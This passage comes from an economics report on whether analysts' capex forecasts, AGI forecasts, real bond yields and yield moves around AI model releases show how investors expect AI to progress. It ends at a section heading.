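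Half of the rise in the consensus between January and August came in a single results season, when Alphabet announced plans to spend $175–185 billion, Amazon $200 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, describe these figures as dramatically above consensus, and by 9 February they had raised their own forecast for the top five companies to about $750 billion. Analysts evidently respond quickly to an announcement with a date and a number, but they failed to predict these announcements from the earlier growth in AI use and abilities. It's hard to say how well anyone could have predicted them, because budgets also depend on private information such as customers' orders.

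Analysts also had decent reasons to expect a slowdown. By Vanguard's figures, spending had dipped from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. In February 2026, according to Cingari, planned capex was set to consume 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which would normally be a limit. But by the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta were all spending more cash than they took in.

A fair forecast can also be too low several years in a row. Suppose there is a 60% chance each year that capex grows by 60%, and a 40% chance that the boom ends and capex falls by 40%. The average is 20% growth, which is what analysts forecast for 2024 and 2025. Three booms in a row would happen about 22% of the time, and the forecast would be far too low each year. A 40% fall is a drastic assumption, so this probably explains only part of the error. But the same surge in demand for AI drove spending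 in all three years and at all five companies, so the 15 errors should be counted as one episode. Hindsight also affects which companies are examined, since these are called hyperscalers because they ended up spending so much.

The latest revisions have gone in both directions. In October Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. In Vanguard's consensus figures, spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. This flat forecast looks more like a rule of thumb than a considered view of 2030, much as DellaVigna and Pollet's theory of limited horizons would predict, although spending will level off eventually.

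### Whether share prices moved first

Prices can adjust quickly even when analysts revise their forecasts slowly. Investors who know that analysts lag can buy before the next upward revision, and prices then won't rise further when the revision is published.

There is some evidence that analysts' forecasts for AI companies lag share prices. NVIDIA's shares had already doubled in 2023 when its sales forecast that May surprised analysts. Goldman Sachs found that, across a group of AI infrastructure companies, the average share had returned 44% in 2025 by mid-December, while the consensus forecast of earnings two years ahead had risen by 9%. Prices had risen by about a third relative to forecast earnings. Investors may have expected the forecasts to catch up, but they may equally have been overpaying, or considering profits after the two years that the forecasts cover.

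If prices had fully anticipated AI spending in 2026, suppliers' shares should have risen little as analysts raised their estimates. But Barron's reports that five companies with high exposure to AI capex, including the cloud firm CoreWeave and the network equipment maker Arista, returned an average of 100% between January and late August. This looks like underreaction at the start of the year, but the investment bank Evercore ISI picked the five in a report published after most of the rise, and lists drawn up that late tend to contain winners. Chip shares also lost their gains for the year in the autumn, so some summer prices may have been too high.

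Higher capex is a cost for the hyperscalers and was often bad news for their shares. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its 2026 capex plan to as much as $205 billion, and the five hyperscalers' shares were down an average of 3.6% for the year by late August. A study of underreaction would have to treat the hyperscalers and their suppliers separately, or the opposite effects on their share prices would partly cancel.

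Such a study would compare suppliers' returns in the weeks before and after each revision. Gains beforehand would mean that investors acted before the analysts did, while gains afterwards would mean that they waited for the analysts. Annual returns can't separate the two, so the evidence so far suggests only that prices moved well ahead of published forecasts in 2023 and 2025, and may still not have moved far enough.

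### Predictions of AI progress

Forecasts of AI abilities show what people know about the technology before anyone has turned that knowledge into profits. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

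The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So these forecasters did not underrate new technology in general. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, which suggests that some of them gave steady trends too little weight.

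Forecasts from a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 had a more even record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts, made around the start of the year, with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
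| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and machine-learning research, too high on software and public concern, and too low on cybersecurity and revenue. Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that with a correct one, even the bolder forecasters would have predicted only about $19 billion. The forecasters were mostly AI enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. If even they predicted test scores much better than sales, investors' main difficulty may be working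 out what technical progress is worth, as Hong and Stein's account of public information would suggest.

All these scores measure errors, but a forecast can be wrong even if nobody was slow to revise it. To test revision, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. One revision can't show a pattern, but if the superforecasters move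 up again in each of the next two surveys, it will start to look as though they are adjusting in stages.

AI progress nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast before the survey had closed. On 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

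### Moving dates for general AI

The longest public record of revisions comes from Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit predictions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site scores people on their accuracy and combines their predictions into a community forecast. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system that can, among other things, pass as human in a long conversation with suspicious judges and assemble a model car.

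*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answer in October 2022 as 2040. By early 2025 it was April 2030. It had moved to April 2033 in copies that the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, and was September 2032 by mid-March. In December 2026 Metaculus again showed April 2030.

The ten-year move between 2022 and 2025 could reflect slow learning if it came in many small steps in the same direction. The later moves don't fit that pattern, because a forecaster who assumed in early 2025 that the date would keep getting earlier would have been wrong for at least a year. The date should also move slightly later as time passes without general AI arriving. If general AI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the median would be the end of 2031. Once 2027 had passed without it, the median would move to the middle of 2032. The return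 to 2030 during 2026 therefore reflects somewhat more evidence for an earlier arrival than the dates alone suggest. But the crowd's membership changes, so not every movement in the median reflects forecasters changing their minds.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how forecasts of the time to human-level AI shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 to beyond where they had started. The lengthening may have been an overreaction to disappointment. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that a combined index of 40 benchmarks was climbing as fast as ever at the time. The public saw OpenAI's GPT-5 as a failure, although it was in line with the trend. There were also better reasons for doubt. Wiblin had believed that much of the progress came from using ever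 more computing power on each answer, which could not have continued for long, and he changed his mind only after a new analysis of the costs. He thinks the events of 2026 have brought human-level AI about one year closer than he had expected.

Experts also disagree too much to provide a single standard for judging the market. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a stricter economic definition, which requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming that most panellists agree this has happened by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An investor who plans for 2050 is in line with that panel but 20 years later than the Metaculus forecast, and the different definitions explain only part of the gap.

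## What the level of long-term interest rates says about AI timelines

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to have died by then, have little or no reason to save today. If savers came to expect either outcome from AI, governments would have to offer much higher interest rates to find lenders. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes using long-term real interest rates to estimate when investors expect transformative AI. The paper defines this as technology that either causes human extinction or makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would double its size in under three years.

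In their original online post, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or bond prices were badly wrong. Their reasoning assumes that savers act on what they expect, that savers would benefit from AI-driven growth or die in an AI-caused extinction, and that informed investors can profit from correcting a wrong interest rate.

### A formula for the real interest rate

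The argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics. With extinction risk shown separately, it is:

r = ρ + σg + δ

Here r is the long-term real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, σ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, g is the growth of their consumption, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If σ is 1, which economists call log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who consume twice as much.

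With log utility, 1% impatience, 2% growth and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everybody knew that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year with 2% growth would make it 8%.

Long-term interest rates rise when investors expect either fast growth or extinction, because both make a future repayment less valuable to the lender. An analyst can therefore look for signs of transformative AI in high rates, but cannot tell from them which of the two outcomes investors expect. Expecting a disaster that would destroy wealth but leave people alive would probably lower rates, because people would save to prepare for it.

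### Growth and interest rates in the past

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and economic growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They found that higher real yields in a given year tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. At the end of 2022, real yields were 1.6% in the US and −0.2% in Britain, from which their rough estimate for ten-year bonds predicted growth of 2.6% and 0.7% a year.

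These data contain less information than the number of points on the graph suggests. Two 20-year periods that start a year apart share 19 years, and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together. Chow and colleagues therefore added real rates calculated from ordinary bonds, using about 30 years of professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They also tested whether real rates rose after forecasters raised their growth expectations and after waves of valuable patents. All these tests supported the link.

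A June 2026 version of the paper reaches a similar result. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) summarises the finding as higher medium-term real rates in countries with faster expected and actual growth. It adds that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship. The newer data are better suited to the question, but none of these economies has grown at close to 30% a year, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size at such growth rates.

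Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on extinction risk, so they looked at how individuals respond to their own risk of death. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This suggests that people plan around a shorter life when a doctor tells them about it, but a disputed forecast about AI may not affect them in the same way.

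### Why stocks are harder to read

Share prices are more ambiguous. Extinction would make shares worthless, but growth also has an unclear effect, because it raises both future dividends and the interest rate at which investors discount them. Which effect is larger depends on σ.

If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, the stock market is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividends. Under the Ramsey rule without extinction risk, this multiple is 1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g). If impatience (ρ) is 1% and σ is 1, the market is worth 100 times dividends however fast the economy grows. With the same impatience and a σ of 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% halves the market's value from 33 to 17 times dividends. When σ is below 1, faster growth makes shares more expensive relative to dividends.

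Economists disagree about which value is realistic, so stock prices could soar whether expectations of growth are rising or falling. An AI company's share price also depends on whether it beats its competitors. Government bonds avoid that complication because their payments don't depend on any company's AI profits.

### What a modest probability does to a yield

Nobody is certain that AI will cause explosive growth, but a probability of it would still raise the yield. The following example, which is not from Chow and colleagues, illustrates by how much. Suppose a government bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 after 20 years. Savers have log utility and 1% annual impatience, and they ignore extinction. They believe annual growth will stay at 2% unless, with probability p, it jumps to 30% after ten years and remains there.

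With continuous compounding, the bond is worth $54.88 if growth stays at 2% and $3.34 if it jumps. Its price today is the average of the two:

price = (1 − p) × $54.88 + p × $3.34

| Chance of 30% growth from year 10 | Price of the bond | 20-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $49.73 | 3.5% |
| 20% | $44.57 | 4.0% |
| 50% | $29.11 | 6.2% |
| 90% | $8.49 | 12.3% |
| 100% | $3.34 | 17.0% |

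A 20% chance raises the yield by only about one percentage point, because investors average what the bond is worth to them in each future. Of the $44.57 price, $43.90 comes from the future in which growth stays ordinary. Averaging the yields of 3% and 17%, weighted by probability, would instead give 5.8%.

Even faster growth would hardly change this result. The yield would rise to 4.1% if there were a 20% chance that the AI boom would make everyone so rich that money lost all value. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond matures would have the same effect.

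An investor could therefore take transformative AI quite seriously and still buy a 20-year bond at 4%. An observer could detect that belief from the yield only by knowing, to within a few tenths of a percentage point, what the yield would have been without AI. The Ramsey rule is far less accurate than that. It gives 3% in this example, but the 30-year real yield in the United States was below zero in March 2022.

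High probabilities of transformative AI are easier to detect in interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) calculates interest rates from full forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, assuming 30% productivity growth afterwards. In the version closest to Chow and colleagues' model, the 30-year real rate is 7.2% with arrival dates based on the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's views and 5.7% with dates from Metaculus, compared with about 2.8% without AI.

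The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the next few years, yet they produced the lower long-term rate. They probably also left a greater chance of no transformative AI within 30 years, and a bond keeps its value in those futures. A long-term yield is therefore more informative about the chance that transformative AI arrives before the bond matures than about the most likely arrival date.

### Whether anybody can profit from the bet

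Chow and colleagues estimate that if bond investors were wrong about AI, there would be at least $1 trillion to gain in the US Treasury market alone. They suggest that people who expect AI soon should borrow while rates are low or bet that rates will rise.

A bet on rising rates can pay well if other investors change their minds in time. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rises from 3% to 4%, the price falls by about 26%, and a short seller gains that amount. But if yields don't rise before AI causes extinction, the short seller dies without profiting from the bet.

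Sudden abundance is nearly as bad for the bet. In the example above, under explosive growth people consume about 25 times as much in year 20 as they do today, so with log utility a dollar won then is worth about as much to them as 4 cents today. In effect, the trade is a bet on what other investors will believe a few years from now, and a fund manager with a sound forecast for 2045 may see no reason to make it.

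Borrowing and spending avoids this problem, since the borrower enjoys the money immediately, but it is a limited way to correct prices. Most households can't borrow at the government's rate, and they have to repay if AI does not arrive. In the example, a 20% chance of explosive growth makes it worthwhile to borrow at up to 4.0% instead of 3.0%, and a bank's ordinary markup could cancel that difference.

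A small group of well-informed people could therefore be right about AI for years without moving yields much. The objection is weaker if most savers expect transformative AI, because they would save less, and rates would rise without anyone needing to place a bet. So low rates are better evidence about what savers in general believe than about what the best-informed people know.

### Whether bondholders share in the growth

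The growth rate in the Ramsey rule has to be the consumption growth of the people whose saving sets the interest rate. Someone who discounts future utility by 1% a year, has log utility, and expects their own consumption to fall by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of zero, even if the economy is growing by 30% a year.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that rich people's decisions matter most for interest rates, so their argument may hold even if only the rich expect to gain. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. But workers could reasonably fear that AI will take their jobs before anybody decides how to share the gains.

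Fear of a personal loss can lower yields substantially because people value money most when they are poor. Suppose the savers in the earlier example see an 80% chance of ordinary growth and a 20% chance that AI will leave them with half of today's consumption in year 20. The yield falls from 3% to about 1.3%. If they also see a 20% chance of sharing in explosive growth, which reduces the chance of ordinary growth to 60%, the yield is about 2%. These savers see a 40% chance of transformative AI, but they accept a lower yield than savers who expect only ordinary growth.

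Maresca has built two models with opposite results. In the 2025 model, AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and control of the AI workers is divided among households according to their wealth at that moment. If each household's share is proportional to its wealth, all households save more to try to get ahead of the others. One-year interest rates rise to about 10% with Cotra's AI timelines and 16% with Metaculus's, while 30-year rates rise to more than 12% in both cases.

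Extra saving raises interest rates in the model because only productive capital, such as machines and company shares, gives a household a claim on the AI workers. Bonds do not, so nobody will hold them unless they pay far more interest. Households initially save around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

Maresca's later model divides people into groups with different opportunities. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the explanation that workers without access to shares save desperately because AI threatens their wages, and their savings push down the safe rate.

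The two models differ mainly in whether worried people can buy a stake in AI. In the first, everybody can, so they avoid bonds, while in the second, many can't, so bonds are all they have. In reality, many households own few or no shares, but anybody with a brokerage account can buy an index fund. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and that range includes every real yield the United States has recorded in 2026.

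Growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones, which further complicates its effect on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might be more useful in 20 years than it is today, so people would save more. Andrews and Farboodi note that the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper lists models with new goods among those in which faster growth need not raise rates. Faster growth is therefore less certain to raise rates than the simple formula suggests, even when everybody shares in it.

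### Safe assets, public debt, inflation and data centres

AI can also change interest rates in ways that have little to do with how much wealth people expect to have. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save a large share of any extra income. Their savings lower interest rates even though nobody has become pessimistic.

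Government debt can raise or lower yields. Heavy borrowing raises them because the government has to attract more lenders. But if AI speeds up growth, tax revenue should rise and the debt should become safer, which would lower yields. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that two extra percentage points of growth would reduce US public debt from about 120% of yearly output to about 65% over 30 years. That could lower the yield by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, enough to hide much of the effect of a small chance of explosive growth.

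Inflation affects even the real yields on inflation-linked bonds, because the central bank usually raises interest rates to control it. Officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, its chair, expects AI to reduce inflation, which would allow the central bank to keep rates lower. Investors who share Warsh's view could expect large benefits from AI and still accept a low yield.

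Borrowing for data centres has the opposite effect. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin cites Meta's bond issue of around $27 billion and says such borrowing is probably already raising interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agrees about the direction but finds that weaker housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. A rise in yields caused by data-centre construction would reflect strong demand for credit today, so it would be weak evidence about whether lenders expect transformative AI in 2040.

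### Real yields in 2026

American real yields are high by recent standards. The table shows selected figures for inflation-linked Treasury bonds.

| Date | Bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 30-year | below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 30-year | 1.6% |
| 31 March 2026 | 30-year | 2.75% |
| 24 April 2026 | due February 2046 | 2.60% |
| 13 July 2026 | 10-year | 2.36% |
| 20 August 2026 | 30-year, at auction | 2.97% |

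The April figure comes from FRED's *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2046* and is the closest match to the 20-year example. The bond yielded 2.60%, less than the example's 3.0% for no chance of explosive growth. Halperin supplied the March 2026 figure and described it as within historical norms. The July figure is Treasury data from YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*.

TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the August auction produced the highest yield in nearly 25 years, up from 2.47% at the bond's first auction in February. If the whole half-point rise had come from a new belief in explosive growth by the mid-2030s, it would correspond to a probability of about 14% of such growth. TipsWatch attributes most of the year's rise to inflation from the war in Iran and to heavier borrowing by governments and companies. Both causes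 are plausible, and neither requires investors to have changed their minds about AI.

By Chow and colleagues' historical estimate, July's ten-year yield of 2.36% would correspond to growth of about 3.4% a year over the next decade, and the autumn's higher yields would correspond to somewhat faster growth. That would be fast for the United States but far below 30%. The yields may also reflect a war and a budget deficit rather than optimism about growth. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

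The gap between yields on shorter and longer bonds may be more informative, because explosive growth that starts in ten years should raise 30-year yields but not ten-year ones. In the example, a 20% chance of such growth would raise the 30-year yield by about 0.7 points. At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year American real yields were both 1.6%. By 13 April 2026, they were 1.92% and 2.67%, a gap of 0.75 points, according to Trading Economics' *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield*.

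The gap would widen if investors had started to take transformative AI seriously. But long-term bonds usually pay a premium because their prices are riskier, and growing public debt can increase that premium. In 2022 the central bank was also raising short-term rates quickly, which tends to narrow the gap. Without a way to remove these effects, the wider gap is only weak evidence that investors' views on AI had changed.

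In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) try to remove the risk premium from bond yields to estimate the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many such estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly what a 20% chance of explosive growth would add in the example. News about government budgets explains at most about a fifth of the rise. News about AI does not explain it, since yields tended to fall around model releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and because so much of it is unexplained, nobody can say how much of the current yield is due to AI.

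During the last technology boom, US productivity grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7% before, according to Klein (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*. Judging by that period, Klein argues, real rates in August 2026 were too low to be consistent with another sustained boom. The highest 30-year real yield since 1999 is 4.40%, well above any in 2026. So bond investors do not appear confident of even a repeat of the 1990s, unless other forces are holding yields down.

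### What companies' spending implies

The largest technology companies are investing as if they expect much more. Wachter and Wachter infer these expectations from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a planned $755 billion in 2026. They assume that the companies expect to break even on the last dollar they invest. In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so the increase implies that the companies expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold.

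They then assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years before 2030. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI makes the economy 5%, 20% or 58% larger by the end of the decade. After 2030, the chance of a jump is 4% a year. Once AI makes up nearly the whole economy, expected growth is about 7% a year.

If people knew for certain that growth would rise from 2% to 7%, the real interest rate would rise by five percentage points under the Ramsey rule with log utility. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with moderately cautious investors, the real rate rises only from 3.63% to 4.16%, while the extra return investors require on shares rises from 0.39% to 3.53%.

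The rate rises so little because the growth comes in rare jumps. In a typical year there is no jump, and people who had counted on one are poorer than they hoped. A safe bond is valuable in those years, especially to cautious investors. With log utility the safe rate rises by almost two percentage points, but with the most cautious investors in the paper it rises by less than a tenth of a point. Investors can therefore expect high growth without bond yields rising much.

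The spending figures are weaker evidence about the distant future. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, so a data centre has to earn most of its return within a few years. A company can have good reasons to build one in 2026 without any view about 2040. The 4% yearly chance of later jumps comes from stock market valuations, so it has all the problems of inferring AI timelines from share prices. The two 50% chances are assumptions meant to represent maximum uncertainty.

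Executives may also overinvest because they are too optimistic or afraid of falling behind a rival. Wachter and Wachter write that if the boom fails, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They leave out the possibility that AI causes a disaster, as Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out. Their paper is better evidence that yields can stay low despite high expectations than that those expectations are right.

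### Long timelines, inattention or neither

Real yields near 3% are strong evidence against the idea that most savers are nearly certain of extinction or of sharing in explosive growth within 20 years. In the example, a 90% chance would raise the 20-year yield to more than 12%, so other factors would have to lower it by over nine points to produce today's yield. The evidence against a 50% chance is weaker, because that would add about three points, and the 30-year real yield has risen by about that much since early 2022 for reasons that mostly seem unrelated to AI.

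Long-term interest rates are poor evidence against a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI. If investors believed in such a chance, the yield would be half a percentage point or a full point higher, which is less than the uncertainty about what the yield would otherwise be. We therefore can't conclude from today's bond market that investors expect transformative AI only after 2056.

Low yields don't establish that investors are inattentive either. Savers who follow AI closely may still hold bonds because they expect to lose their jobs, prefer a safe asset in an uncertain future, or see no way to profit from a bet on 2045. A survey asking large bond investors when they expect transformative AI, and whether they expect to be richer or poorer afterwards, would do more to distinguish these explanations than another year of yield data.

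## How bond yields moved around AI model releases

Many forces besides AI affect the level of long-term yields, but some of them change little in a few weeks. Economists can therefore also measure how yields change around the dates of AI news. Andrews and Farboodi did this for US government bonds and found that long-term yields fell around major model releases. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, yields should have risen if the models were better than expected.

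### Thirty release dates

The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from July 2026, covers 30 model release dates, starting with ChatGPT's in November 2022 and ending in December 2025. They chose releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these companies most consistently had models near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. They tracked yields for 15 and for 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) before and after each release.

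The windows are long because information about a model can leak before its release, but long windows overlap. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell inside nearly four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. If a day comes five days after a Google release and ten days before an OpenAI one, the regression splits the change between the typical effect five days after a release and the typical effect ten days before one. The method fully separates the releases only if they all affect yields in the same way, which is unlikely.

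Bond yields fell around AI model releases, on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern. For a 20-year bond with a single final payment, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 2%.

### How strong the evidence is

To check whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and ran the same regression on each set. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the real one if releases had no effect on yields.

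For ten-year bonds over the 15-day window, the p-value was below 0.01. But the test covered 12 combinations of bond type and maturity, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the p-value was 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window, against the usual threshold of 0.05. An overall result must also account for the use of two windows, most simply by doubling the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078.

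The placebo test assumes that release dates are random within a year, but a company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran another test that kept the real dates and shifted the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This required later data, so they could use only 22 of the dates. The corrected p-values were 0.080 and 0.150.

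The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

| Corrected p-value, placebo test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
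| 17 releases, forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 releases, forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the correlation was 0.61. In the longer window, it was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

The split depends on which forecast is used. In their September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi looked at two Metaculus questions. Around the 2023 and 2024 releases, the forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved earlier, while the date for a more demanding form of general AI did not clearly change. They later sorted the releases by the more demanding question, when they already knew that yields had fallen. Forecasters may also have been responding to other events during those weeks.

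Other news could have moved yields. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day in March 2023. Leaving out that release date, or any other single date, gives similar results. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes the results statistically insignificant, though yields still fall around the 17 good-news releases. The fall in long-maturity yields around those releases remains significant after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

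Share prices give less support, because the S&P 500 and NVIDIA's shares mostly followed the same paths around releases as around placebo dates. Investors who learned something important enough to move the whole Treasury market would probably also change their view of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips. Better models may push share prices in opposite directions by changing both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Alternatively, something other than AI may have moved bond yields.

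### From 15 releases to 30

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first reported this finding a year earlier, in *Pricing Transformative AI*. They averaged yields around 15 releases and found that yields on many bonds fell by nearly 12 basis points. The table compares the two versions. Its last two rows give alternative explanations of the fall, each calculated as if it were the only cause.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
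|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15 | 30 |
| Period | 2023–2024 | November 2022–December 2025 |
| Companies | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Days on either side | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| Implied cut in expected yearly consumption growth, per release | 0.105 points | 0.049 points |
| Implied cut in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.21 points | 0.098 points |

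The consumption figures assume a relative risk aversion of 2, a moderate dislike of risk. The implied effect per release fell by half while the number of releases doubled, so the total hardly changed.

Some dates changed as well. The early versions dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and the latest dates it to 15 May. OpenAI's o1 was missing at first, then appeared under December 2024, and now appears under September, when OpenAI released a preview. Each of these choices is defensible, but with so few events they can affect the result.

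Andrews and Farboodi also changed their interpretation. In the first version they suggested that recent releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. They now list several explanations, some of them optimistic, and say they cannot use their data to distinguish between them.

### Timing and attention

If releases did cause the fall in yields, its timing does not look like underreaction. If markets had underreacted, yields would have kept drifting down after a release, but most of the fall seems to have come before it, and yields then stayed lower. Someone who bought bonds on release day would therefore have gained little from the fall.

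The early start could mean some investors learned about the models in advance. METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and British and American government institutes tested o1 before the public could use it. Rumours can also spread well before a launch. But yields began to fall two to three weeks before the releases, and if early testers caused this, a few people would have had to influence one of the largest markets in the world.

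Some of the early movement could also be a response to earlier releases. In February 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the 17th, 24th and 27th, so the days before one release were also the days after another. Unrelated news or chance could explain the rest.

Two other findings make it less likely that bond investors were responding to important news. In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi found that yield moves around releases were unusual in their direction but no larger than normal. They had expected large moves both up and down, since some models are better than expected and others are worse. In the 2026 version, they found no systematic change in Treasury trading volume around releases.

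Even a real and prompt response to releases would not show that investors price the progress made between them. If yields consistently moved in one direction after releases, that suggests the news kept surprising investors in the same way. Investors may have priced each release at once but been too slow to learn from the trend, or AI may have progressed faster than they could reasonably have forecast.

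One could look for slow pricing in periods without releases, but few remain because the longer windows around releases cover every trading day of 2025.

### Why better AI might lower yields

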